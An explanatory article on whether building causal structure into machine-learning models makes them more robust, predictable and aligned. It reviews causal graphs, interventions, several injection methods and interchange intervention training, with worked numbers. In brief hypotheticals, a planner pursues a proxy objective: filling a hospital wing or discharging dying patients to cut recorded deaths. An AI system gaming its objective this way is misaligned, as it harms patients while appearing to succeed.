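# Building causal knowledge into machine-learning models: does it make them more robust, predictable and aligned?

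## What it means for a model to contain causal knowledge

Causal modelling is the study of how to represent causes and effects mathematically and work out from data what an action would bring about. It began in the 1920s with the statistical work of the American biologist Sewall Wright, and economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and computer scientists have added to it since. Machine learning developed largely separately. A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the parameters sit in layers of simple connected units. This training picks up which things go together, such as certain patterns of pixels and the label "dog", or buying toothpaste and buying floss.

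Many researchers think machine-learning systems would behave better if they represented what causes what, as well as statistical associations. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of causation, argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that a system confined to association cannot answer questions about actions it has never seen anyone try, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues went further in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), calling causal reasoning a critical step towards AI that is safe, robust and aligned with the social good. This claim is much broader than Pearl's point about statistics, and the meaning of "causal knowledge" changes more than once between the two.

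### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule (a mechanism) by which each variable gets its value from its causes. Bareinboim and colleagues write the rule for a variable $V_i$ as

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of its direct causes inside the model and $u_i$ for background influences that the model leaves unexplained. A probability distribution over the background influences completes the model. The missing arrows carry a good deal of the content, since leaving one out amounts to claiming that one thing has no direct effect on another.

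In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severity affects both treatment and death, and treatment affects death, so the causal graph of these three variables has three arrows.

| | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (500 patients) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
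| Mild (500 patients) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 500 (34%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both of the top rows. On its own, the bottom row makes the treatment look deadly, because the doctors give it mostly to patients who were likely to die anyway.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X from outside. It overrides the rule that normally produces X and leaves every other rule unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows pointing into X. A randomised trial does the same thing physically by assigning treatment with a coin flip instead of the doctors' judgement, so severity no longer affects who gets treated. Suppose the hospital treats everyone. Half the patients are still severe and half mild, and 40% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones die, so the overall death rate is 25%. If the hospital treats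 no one, the rates are 60% and 20%, and the overall rate is 40%. The treatment therefore prevents 15 deaths per hundred patients, although the raw comparison showed six more deaths per hundred among treated patients than among untreated ones.

Pearl gives the general formula for a graph of this shape, with x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for the variable that influences both:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

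The observed rate, P(y | x), has the same form except that its weights are P(z | x), the mix of severity among people who got that treatment. For the treated patients this gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The rate under intervention uses the mix in the whole population, which gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

The formula holds only if nothing besides severity influences both treatment and death. If the doctors also favoured younger patients for treatment, the 25% figure could be wrong and nothing in the table would show it. Pearl states that a graph like this one, with an arrow between every pair of variables, has no testable implications, so the data cannot be used to check the assumptions on which the answer depends.

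A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose doctors left a severely ill woman untreated and she died. Would treatment have saved her? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a three-step procedure for answering such questions. The first step uses what happened to her to update the probabilities of her background influences. The second replaces the model's rule for whether she is treated with the fixed value "treated". The third uses the altered model to calculate the probability that she would have survived.

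The updating needs more than death rates. Two different stories about the severe patients produce exactly the rates in the table. In one, 40% die whatever anyone does, 20% die only if untreated, and 40% live regardless. In the other, 60% die only if untreated and the remaining 40% die only if treated. A randomised trial of any size would fail to distinguish the two, but the chance that treatment would have saved the woman is one in three in the first story and 100% in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does the same calculation for a man who sues his employer over asbestos and lung cancer, and finds that the probability that the asbestos made the difference could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. Because that range includes values on both sides of 50%, a court that asks for "more probable than not" could not decide the case from those figures.

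Counterfactuals about groups can be easier to answer than counterfactuals about individuals. If the 500 treated patients had gone without treatment, 400 of them would have faced a death rate of 60% and the other 100 a rate of 20%, so about 260 would have died instead of 170. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates counterfactual distributions with a quantity of this type, the outcome under one treatment among people who actually received another.

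Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing implies about another, intervention concerns what doing something would bring about, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different. Counterfactuals are the top level because a model that can answer them can also answer the other two kinds of question. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues formalized this claim, proving that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels.

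In their own drug example, the bias runs in the opposite direction to that in the hospital example above. Patients who take the drug survive 74% of the time and those who do not 32%, but giving it to everyone would yield 25% survival, against 40% for giving it to no one. The doctors prescribe the drug based on a symptom that only naturally resistant patients develop, and it helps those patients but harms the others. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug. A larger sample of the same records would not have revealed any of this, but assumptions about the graph can, which is how the hospital's 25% was calculated from purely observational data.

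### Three things that go by the name

One thing people mean by "causal knowledge in a model" is that the model represents true causal facts about the world. A system has such knowledge of the hospital if it outputs 25% when asked for the death rate under universal treatment. This definition doesn't depend on how the system is organised inside. In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, a position paper about robots and other systems that act physically, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) call it a misconception that predictive models cannot be causal. They argue that a predictor trained on the results of active interventions can count as causal without any explicit causal theory behind it. An ordinary network trained on a large enough randomised trial of the hospital's treatment would output figures close to 25% and 40%, and it could do so without any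 internal part that corresponds to severity.

Other researchers say a model contains causal knowledge when its computation follows a causal graph that somebody specified. Certain internal stages represent severity, treatment and death, for example, and information passes between them only along the graph's arrows. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules or structure, describes two general ways to put knowledge into a network: build it into the architecture, or add penalties during training for violating it. The network's computation can match the graph even when the graph is wrong about the world.

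If an engineer in the hospital example drew one arrow backwards, as though treatment made people severely ill, the resulting network would conform perfectly to its graph and fit the hospital's records exactly as well as the correct one. But it would predict 34% deaths if everyone gets the treatment and 28% if no one does, which are the misleading figures from the bottom row. Chiatti and colleagues say that causal models can provide strong assurances so long as their specification is correct.

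The phrase can also refer to a system's objective. Suppose the hospital scores a planning system by families' ratings, which are high when patients recover. In the records, ratings are also high in the east wing, because the hospital sends its mild cases there. An objective fitted to those records might reward moving patients to the east wing. An objective that depended on the causes of what people value would reward recovery, because that is what makes families value the care.

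Accurate causal knowledge does not give a planner that objective. A planner could have a correct causal model of the whole hospital, in a network whose structure matches the graph exactly, and still aim to fill the east wing. The model would only make it better at getting patients moved. Conversely, a planner could have the right objective, recovery, but take its beliefs from the bottom row of the table and withhold the treatment from everyone. It would then lose 15 more patients in every hundred than it needed to.

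### The case for building it in

The argument that causal knowledge would make AI safer rests on four premises.

1. Engineers can put causal structure into a trained network, and it stays there.
2. The structure makes the network's behaviour more robust.
3. The structure makes the network's behaviour more predictable.
4. Robustness and predictability gained in this way help with alignment.

Robustness here means that a system maintains the score it had in training, whatever that was, under distribution shift, when the data it receives in use differ from its training data. Predictability is how well an observer can forecast a system's outputs in situations not yet seen. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers or users intend. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others, though ordinary talk about "reliable" AI doesn't distinguish between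 them.

A system can have any two of robustness, predictability and alignment without the third. A system that lowers a hospital's recorded deaths by discharging dying patients may work equally well in every hospital in the country, and staff who understand the trick can easily forecast its decisions. It is robust and predictable but badly misaligned. A system whose goal really is recovery might choose excellent treatments wherever it is installed, but on grounds so intricate that no doctor can guess its next choice. It is robust and aligned but unpredictable. A simple program with the same goal might treat anyone whose blood reading passes a fixed threshold. If a new hospital's machine reads too high, the program will overtreat, and everyone who knows about the machine can foresee this. The program is predictable and aligned but not robust.

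The fourth premise therefore needs its own argument, since "robust" and "predictable" do not imply "aligned". The argument has a further gap because "causal" can mean something different in each premise. The premise about building structure into the model concerns the network's computation. The premise about robustness is appealing mostly because it suggests true knowledge about the world. Alignment depends on the objective. Evidence could support every premise on its own reading and still leave the conclusion unsupported.

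Advocates also differ in how much they claim. Pearl wrote in 2018 that the problem of robustness "requires a causal model of the environment". In August 2026, Chiatti and colleagues said only that a causal perspective could improve generalisation, particularly under shifts in the data. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, though it leaves open whether another method would work as well.

*Causality, Transformative AI and alignment*, a post by Hobbhahn and Seiler, gave an early version of the safety case, at a time when GPT-3 was the language model they planned to experiment on. Knowing that people who take a drug tend to be less ill is not enough to decide whether to take it. The drug may help, less ill people may take more of it, or something else may cause both. An AI that has to choose actions well therefore plausibly needs a causal model, and Hobbhahn and Seiler expect any AI powerful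 enough to transform society to have one. If that model is slightly wrong, its predictions will fail outside the conditions of training. The post therefore argues that safety researchers should find out which causal models AI systems contain. Being more certain about this might make language models easier to control and give people more confidence about their predictions.

Hobbhahn and Seiler argue more for inspecting causal knowledge than for installing it. They expect causal models to come mostly from data, though humans might help shape them, and they accept that such a model could be anywhere in a network's weights. They say little about objectives. They call the importance of causality a hunch, worry that AI might pick up the human habit of seeing causes where there are none, and grant that correlations are often enough. For example, someone who hears an alarm has reason to be careful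 whatever set it off, and needs to know whether the cause was a fire or an earthquake only to choose what to do next.

The post argues that causal models need far less data because they are sparse. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables has 2²⁰ − 1 independent parameters, or 1,048,575 (the post prints 1,048,576, one more than its formula gives). If the variables form four independent groups of five, each group needs 2⁵ − 1 = 31 parameters, for a total of 124.

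The arithmetic is correct, but the saving comes from independence, not causality. The figure of 124 is the parameter count for four groups of variables that are independent of one another, with any pattern allowed inside each group. A graph without arrows, which records only which variables depend on which, expresses that independence with the same 124 parameters. Arrows also don't guarantee a saving. If the 20 variables are put in order and each one influences all the later ones, the count is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹, which is again 1,048,575.

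Changing the direction of the arrows doesn't always change the number of parameters. In the standard example, given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same independences follow whether X causes Y and Y causes Z, Z causes Y and Y causes X, or Y causes both X and Z. With yes-or-no variables, each of these models needs five parameters. The hospital's causal model needs seven (one for severity, two for treatment, four for death), as many as a plain table of the three variables, but only the causal model can be used to calculate the 25% figure.

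A related argument in the post does depend on the arrows pointing the right way. Hobbhahn and Seiler appeal to the principle of independent mechanisms, which says that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. A system that stores the mechanisms separately therefore has to relearn only the one that changed. If the hospital's doctors started deciding treatment by coin flip, the mix of severity and the four death rates in the upper rows of the table would stay the same, and only the rule for treatment would need a new estimate.

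A model could describe the old data equally well in a different order, starting with who died, then who among the dead and the living had treatment, then who was severely ill. After the switch to coin flips, it would have to relearn every part of this description. The overall death rate rises from 31% to 32.5%, the treated share of the dead drops from 55% to 38%, and the severe share of the treated dead drops from 94% to 80%. A system that had only learned that treated patients die more often would do worse still, since treated patients now die less often than untreated ones (25% against 40%).

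This is the best reason to expect causal structure to make a model robust, but it has limits. Pearl says that a machine cannot be expected to perform well in a changed environment "unless the changes are localized and identified". If a new strain of the disease changed the four death rates, even a model with every causal arrow correct would keep giving the old rates until someone collected new data.

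## Making a network's inputs and outputs obey a known causal graph

The safety case depends on engineers being able to put causal structure into a trained network. This is easiest to try with tables of data, because each column can correspond directly to one variable in a causal graph. Engineers can build causal knowledge into the architecture, penalise violations during training, or change the input data, as Youssef describes in *Incorporating Causal Prior Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*.

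### Cutting connections that the graph rules out

Russo and Toni (2022), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, change the architecture by deleting connections. They build on CASTLE, an earlier design with one sub-network for each variable. The sub-networks share their middle layers, and each predicts its own variable from all the others. In the hospital example, one would predict death from severity and treatment, another would predict treatment from severity and death, and a third would predict severity from treatment and death.

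Russo and Toni then check these connections against a causal graph. Where the graph has no arrow from variable i to variable k, they set to zero every weight (the strength of a connection) leading from i into the sub-network for k. Training adjusts only the remaining weights. For example, death doesn't cause treatment, so the treatment sub-network would keep severity as an input but drop death. Each prediction can then depend only on the variable's direct causes in the graph. The network learns from data how those causes combine, since the graph doesn't specify this.

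The same design can also propose a graph. The strength of the link from i to k is

$$w_{ik} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{h} \left(\Theta_1^{i,j,k}\right)^2}$$

where the terms in the sum are the first-layer weights from variable i to each of the h hidden units in the sub-network for k. The procedure draws an arrow from i to k if this number exceeds both the strength of the reverse link and a chosen threshold. An expert can strike out arrows that make no sense and retrain the network without them.

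Russo and Toni report predictions up to 2.4 times better than CASTLE's and, on a different dataset, up to 85% fewer first-layer weights. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Training rows | CASTLE | With injected graph | Links before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (squared error, lower is better) | 100 | 7.05 | 2.94 | 72 → 31 |
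| | 20,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 | |
| Boston house prices (squared error) | 500 | 21.95 | 20.45 | 182 → 48 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 (AUC, higher is better) | 100 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 210 → 46 |
| | 20,000 | 0.76 | 0.86 | |
| HELOC: loan repayment (AUC) | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 552 → 85 |

The 2.4-fold gain comes from the first row of the table, where CASTLE's error varied widely between runs (mean 7.05, standard deviation 12.81). The main results mark this gain as highly significant, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.123, which matches what the reported means and standard deviations imply. With 20,000 rows of data, injecting the graph increased the error by 55%. The 85% reduction comes from HELOC, where accuracy stayed within 0.01 of CASTLE's at every data size.

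According to the appendix's figures, the injected network was significantly better in 7 of the 22 comparisons (5 of them on Adult), significantly worse in 4, and not clearly different in the other 11. The usual result was therefore a much smaller network with similar accuracy.

Russo and Toni extracted the graphs behind these numbers from trained networks, not from experts, and chose the threshold that gave the best predictions. The Adult graph had arrows from income to sex and age. Deleting the absurd arrows left the AUC at 0.86. This is unsurprising, because those arrows affect the sub-networks for sex and age, not the inputs of the sub-network that predicts income. In a separate test, Russo and Toni injected only common-sense assumptions, such as that nothing in the table causes a person's age. None of these assumptions removes an arrow into income, and the AUC with 20,000 rows was 0.77,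 against CASTLE's 0.76. The large gain on Adult came from dropping inputs to get the best predictions, so it is weak evidence for the value of causal knowledge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, instead lay out the whole network in the order of the graph. In their causality-informed neural network, variables with no incoming arrows become inputs, variables with arrows both in and out become units in the middle, and variables with only incoming arrows become outputs. In the hospital example, severity would be an input, treatment a middle unit and death an output. Training reduces the prediction errors for the middle and output variables together. All the inputs feed one shared hidden layer, so the design fixes the order of the groups but doesn't individually block each connection that has no arrow in the graph.

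With several errors to reduce at once, an update that improves one prediction can worsen another. Zhang and colleagues remove the conflicting part of such updates. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two errors (the directions of change that training would follow) and they point against each other, g₁ becomes

$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

This helped slightly, lowering the error on the Boston housing data from 0.083 to 0.081.

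The full method had the lowest error on all five public datasets tested. On Boston housing its error was 0.081, against 0.117 for a plain network and 0.102 for one trained with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches units off during training. On crime rates its error was 0.318, against 0.407 and 0.383. On a chemical dataset its advantage was very small (0.280, against 0.293 and 0.286).

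The same experiments provide an outside test of Russo and Toni's injection method. With the same hand-corrected graphs, the method lowered CASTLE's error by 0.4% to 8%, always by less than the standard deviation across runs. Both teams tested on held-out rows from the dataset they trained on. Lower error on those rows is useful, but it is weak evidence of robustness because the conditions were the same as in training.

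### Penalising the wrong effect

Experts often can't draw a whole graph but do know roughly what one input should do. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, turn that knowledge into a penalty. Their loss, the number that training reduces, is the ordinary prediction error plus λR, where λ sets the weight of the penalty and

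$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\left\{0,\ \lVert \nabla_j f \odot M - \delta G^j \rVert_1 - \epsilon\right\}$$

Here ∇ⱼf holds the slopes of the network's output for training example j, meaning how fast the output changes with each input. M removes the inputs the experts have no opinion about, δGʲ holds the slopes they expect, and ε is the tolerance. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Because the method uses slopes, an expert can specify just the shape of an effect, such as "rising" or "U-shaped". The method then picks the curve of that shape with the best validation accuracy.

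Suppose a network predicts body mass index (BMI), and experts expect each extra mile run per week to lower BMI by 0.1, with a tolerance of 0.02. For one person in the training data, the network's prediction rises by 0.05 per mile, so the slope is off by 0.15, which is 0.13 more than the tolerance. For a second person, the prediction falls by 0.09 per mile, which is within the tolerance and incurs no penalty. R is then (0.13 + 0)/2 = 0.065, and with λ = 2 it adds 0.13 to the loss. Correcting the first slope would lower the total loss even if the prediction error rose by 0.12.

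The expert must also specify whether they mean the total or the direct effect. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of owning dogs, which might lower BMI only by making people walk more. If each dog adds five miles of walking a week and each of those miles lowers BMI by 0.1, the total effect of a dog on BMI is −0.5, while its direct effect, with miles held fixed, is zero. To penalise the total effect, engineers need to know which variables lie between the input and the output and how those variables respond to the input. Without that part of the graph, they can penalise only the direct effect.

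On simulated data about grape yields, where the true effects are known, the penalty cut the error in the network's estimate of potassium's direct effect from 0.216 to 0.000, and of acidity's from 0.600 to 0.064. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.95% to 82.60%. It fell more on the Boston housing data, from 88.2% to 85.3%. For real datasets, Kancheti and colleagues measured the learned effects against the same expectations they had used in training, so a close match shows only that the network learned the effects the experts expected.

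In their results on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the penalty pushed the direct effect of race close to zero, but disparities between groups remained. The ratio of favourable predictions for African American defendants to those for the privileged group, where 1 would be parity, rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. For Native American defendants it rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and for Asian defendants it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Disparities can remain because the groups can also differ in other inputs that affect the predictions.

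When Kancheti and colleagues added heavy random noise to test data on cars' fuel economy, the penalised network was 79.74% accurate and the ordinary one 68.35%. With light noise, the ordinary network was slightly better, at 86.07% against 84.80%. They also trained networks on the function sin(x) + eʸ for y between 0 and 1 and tested them for y between 1 and 2. The penalty lowered the squared error from 21.75 to 20.29, which is still a typical error of about 4.5 on true values between roughly 2.7 and 8.2. The penalty applies only at the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee correct slopes beyond them.

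### When the graph is wrong

Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Boston housing data show that a wrong graph can make predictions worse. When they built their network from a graph that an algorithm had found in the data, its error was 0.187, compared with 0.117 for the plain network. People then removed three arrows, including one from the number of rooms in a home to the share of poorer residents, and added one from crime to house prices. The error fell to 0.091. Adding expected slopes reduced it further, to 0.082.

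A few arrows mattered so much because the network takes as inputs only the variables without incoming arrows. The false arrows pointed at the share of poorer residents and at access to highways, so the network had to estimate both from other columns even though their true values were in the table. The algorithm had linked crime to nothing, so the network left it out. Much of the improvement probably came from restoring information that the wrong graph had removed.

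The corrections relied on judgement. Zhang and colleagues suggest imagining a change in one variable and asking whether a second would respond if all the others stayed fixed. On a dataset of Facebook posts, they removed 22 of the algorithm's arrows and added seven, six of which reversed arrows they had removed. Other experts could easily have produced a different graph, and the data might not have shown which graph was right, just as the hospital's records could not show that an arrow was backwards.

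Algorithms have difficulty recovering a causal graph even when the data were simulated from a known one. Russo and Toni's method recovered about 75% of the arrows on average when there was one arrow per variable, and under 40% when there were five. Supplying a fifth of the true arrows in advance significantly increased how many of the rest it found, but only at the two smallest data sizes. Prediction error did not change significantly at any size.

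A correct graph can also hurt prediction, because effects are often good evidence about their causes. In the hospital example, 400 of the 500 treated patients are severely ill, so knowing that someone was treated helps predict severity. But nothing in the graph causes severity, so Russo and Toni's method would cut every input to the sub-network that predicts it, leaving the same answer for everyone. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with wine quality, which their algorithm had placed at the start of an arrow. They had to reverse the arrow before their network could predict quality at all. Allowing only causes as inputs makes sense for planning an action but is a poor rule for diagnosis.

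### When nobody has named the variables

A photograph of two balls is a grid of pixels, with no separate entry for the distance between them. Causal representation learning aims to recover causal variables like this distance, and the arrows between them, from raw data such as images or text. Its central difficulty is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data would be enough to single out the right variables.

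Suppose each image depends on two independent hidden quantities, A and B, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Now define

$$S = \frac{A + B}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad D = \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{2}}$$

S and D are also independent, and they have the same distributions and contain the same information as A and B. A model built on S and D can generate the same images with the same frequencies as one built on A and B. But an intervention on A alone changes both S and D. More images of the same kind cannot identify the right pair, so learning it requires extra information such as labels, interventions or assumptions about the mechanisms.

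*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test than the 2022 and 2023 experiments on tables, and it uses images. A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict how its environment behaves and responds to actions. In this setup, an encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a transition network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and an action. Ding and colleagues insert a causal layer between the encoder and the transition network. This layer rewrites the hidden state as a set of variables connected by a learned graph, with a penalty for loops in the graph.

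Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and transition network as usual. The second freezes them and trains the causal layer, partly by matching its variables to the true state of the simulator that produced the images, such as the positions and speeds of objects. The third freezes everything except the transition network, which learns to work with a mixture of the old and new hidden states.

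Ding and colleagues tested eight existing world models, with and without the plug-in, in four simulated environments. In the ordinary test, the model had to pick what happened next from a set of candidate futures. For the counterfactual test, they changed something in the simulator, such as an object's position, and reran it, and the model had to pick the new outcome. The table gives the change in first-choice accuracy when the plug-in was added, in percentage points, averaged across the eight models and calculated from their results.

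| Environment | Counterfactual | Ordinary, one step ahead | Ordinary, ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | +11.3 | +5.1 | +0.8 |
| Chemistry | +3.3 | −10.3 | −16.1 |
| 2D shapes | +2.9 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 3D cubes | +1.1 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

Counterfactual accuracy rose in 21 of the 32 pairings and fell in 10. Ordinary prediction ten steps ahead got worse in 19 pairings and better in 11. In chemistry, one model's ten-step accuracy fell from 78% to 25%. Nearly all of the average drop in one-step accuracy in chemistry came from a single model, whose accuracy fell from 99.5% to 16%.

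Ding and colleagues emphasise an average relative gain of 102.5% on the gravity task; the median relative gain was 41%. Two of the eight models raised the average by each going from about 11% to 41%. The comparisons also use a single random seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The paper's ablation, which removed one component at a time, suggests that the causal layer contributed only part of the gain. On the gravity task's counterfactual test, one unmodified model scored 11.50% and the full method scored 31.00%. The method scored 27.67% with the causal layer bypassed and the other training changes kept, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained without the layer. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for ranking the right answer near the top, the unmodified model scored slightly higher than the full method (52.96 against 52.15).

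The ablation also shows that the method depends heavily on being given the variables. Without the step that matches the layer to the simulator's true state, ordinary one-step accuracy fell from 91% to 9%. Ding and colleagues prove that their layer can identify the true graph, but the proof requires unlimited data, perfect optimisation and state labels that leave only one possible choice of variables, so it doesn't cover images without such labels. In the example above, labels for A and B would rule out S and D.

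Ordinary photographs and text have no simulator state to copy. Researchers can use invariance methods to try to get extra information from the differences between environments. In interchange intervention training, a person first writes down the causal model, and the network is then trained so that its internal steps match it.

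## Training a network's internal steps to match a causal model

A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might add a and b first or b and c first. Both orders give the same answers, so testing the answers can't show which one the network uses. Interchange intervention training is a way to choose the order by adjusting the network until changes to its internal state have the effects that a chosen causal model predicts.

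### Swapping activations between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the method, which has four steps.

1. Write a causal model of the task. For the sum, it could have the inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable S = a + b, and the output S + c.
2. Assign each intermediate variable to a part of the network. Ten particular units might stand for S.
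3. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations of the assigned units (the numbers they pass on). Then run the network on a second input, called the base, but replace those units' activations with the recorded ones. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model, and penalise the network if its output differs from the causal model's.

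Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). Without a swap, the answers are 6 and 15. In the causal model, the source's value of S, which is 9, replaces the base's value of 3. The base still supplies c = 3, so the output is 12. The network should also give 12 after the swap. If it still gives 6, the ten units have no influence on the answer. An answer of 15 suggests that they carry the whole sum, and an answer of 9 suggests that they carry only one of the three numbers.

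An answer of 12 doesn't show which sum the units carry, because each number in this source is three more than its counterpart in the base. Units that carried b + c or a + c would also give 12. A source of (4, 5, 10) would distinguish a + b from the other two sums, since units carrying a + b would still give 12 and the others would give 16. Training therefore needs many pairs of base and source inputs.

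*PLOT* (2026), a paper on finding where a network stores a variable, writes the swap with the same do(...) notation as an intervention in a causal graph. With N for the network, C for the causal model, U for the assigned units and V for their variable, the combined loss is

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{b} \ell\big(N(b),\, y_b\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(N_{U \leftarrow s}(b),\, C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

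The first part is the ordinary error on each base input b, whose correct answer is $y_b$. The second part compares the two outputs after a swap from source s. ℓ measures the error, and the two λ's weight the two parts. If the network gives 6.5 for the base and 11 after the swap, then with squared errors and both weights at 1, this pair contributes 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The swap penalty adjusts both how the network processes the source, so that the ten units come to carry a + b, and how the later layers use those units when processing the base.

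A causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the output of every matched swap. Geiger and colleagues prove that a swap loss of zero over all pairs guarantees this. No term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means every term is zero, and ℓ must be chosen so that it is zero only when the two outputs match. The guarantee also covers the network's ordinary outputs, because the pairs include those in which base and source are the same input and the swap changes nothing. When the match is imperfect, researchers report interchange accuracy, the percentage of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same output.

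Correct answers alone are no guarantee of a match. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it has two internal units,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. All four possible inputs get the right answer. Now assign the first input to h₁ and the second to h₂, and take h₁ from the source (1, 0) and h₂ from the base (0, 1). The causal model combines a true first input with a true second input and gives "true". The network's total is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it gives "false". It normally relies on the small contribution that each unit gets from the other input. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. One training update raised this to 100% without changing any of the ordinary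 answers.

The guarantee has limits. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and a computer can check them all. Nobody can check every possible pair of photographs, so researchers test a sample. When a causal model has several intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues swap one at a time, so the loss doesn't directly test the effect of swapping two together. A zero loss is also no evidence that the causal model is right. If someone had written S = a − b by mistake, the swap penalty would push the network towards wrong sums.

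### Experiments with digits, letters and blood glucose

In Geiger and colleagues' first experiment, each input is a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit is a pointer. A pointer from 0 to 3 means the answer is the top-right digit, 4 to 6 means the bottom-left one, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right one. The causal model has a variable for each digit and a rule for following the pointer. It doesn't specify how to read handwriting, which the network learns from examples. The training images leave each digit out of one of the three answer positions. For example, the top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3. The experiment tests whether the network generalises to the missing combinations of digit and position.

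| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange training plus multi-task | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| Interchange training, same position only | 0.09% | 16.88% |

All six networks were over 99% accurate on the training images. Multi-task training lets a simple classifier identify each digit from the units assigned to it. Data augmentation pastes a digit from one image into another and uses the causal model to label the result.

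Data augmentation, which uses the same causal model but changes only the images, reached 90.90% accuracy. This suggests that most of the gain didn't require controlling the network's internal steps. Swapping activations added three percentage points. Both methods move digits between positions, which exposes the network to combinations missing from its training data. When Geiger and colleagues allowed swaps only between the same position in two images, test accuracy fell to almost zero.

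In the second experiment, a network turned commands about coloured shapes on a grid into sequences of actions. The test commands and grids again differed from those in training. For example, the network had trained on yellow circles and red squares but not yellow squares.

| Test of generalisation | Ordinary | Multi-task | Interchange | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour and shape | 56.0% | 76.9% | 74.1% | 80.4% |
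| New size and shape | 41.7% | 39.5% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
| New direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Longer routes | 5.7% | 9.1% | 10.2% | 25.8% |

The combination did best on every test, but it still failed most of the time on new directions and longer routes. Geiger and colleagues report no data-augmentation result for this task, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on swapping activations.

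The third experiment shows most clearly that a network can be accurate without matching the causal model internally. BERT, a language model, had to label one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it, or neither. Interchange training brought both its accuracy and its interchange accuracy to nearly 100%. Data augmentation made it just as accurate, but its interchange accuracy stayed very low. Geiger and colleagues measure interpretability by interchange accuracy, since a high score means the causal model can stand in for the network. But interchange training targets this score directly, and the experiments didn't test whether people understood the trained networks any better.

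*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to teach a language model spelling. Most language models process text in chunks called tokens, often whole words, so the letters inside a token are not part of their input. Huang and colleagues assigned 16 numbers inside T5, a small language model, to each letter of a token. In one task, the model had to reverse a string. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", replacing the base's third letter with the source's first gives "abd", so the model should output "dba".

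The table gives accuracy on tokens that were not in the training data. ByT5 is a version of T5 that reads text character by character.

| Task | T5 | T5 with interchange training | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 0.25% | 28.01% | 99.09% |
| Unscrambling a word | 2.91% | 72.63% | 74.71% |
| Finding a hidden word | 24.07% | 61.27% | 68.62% |
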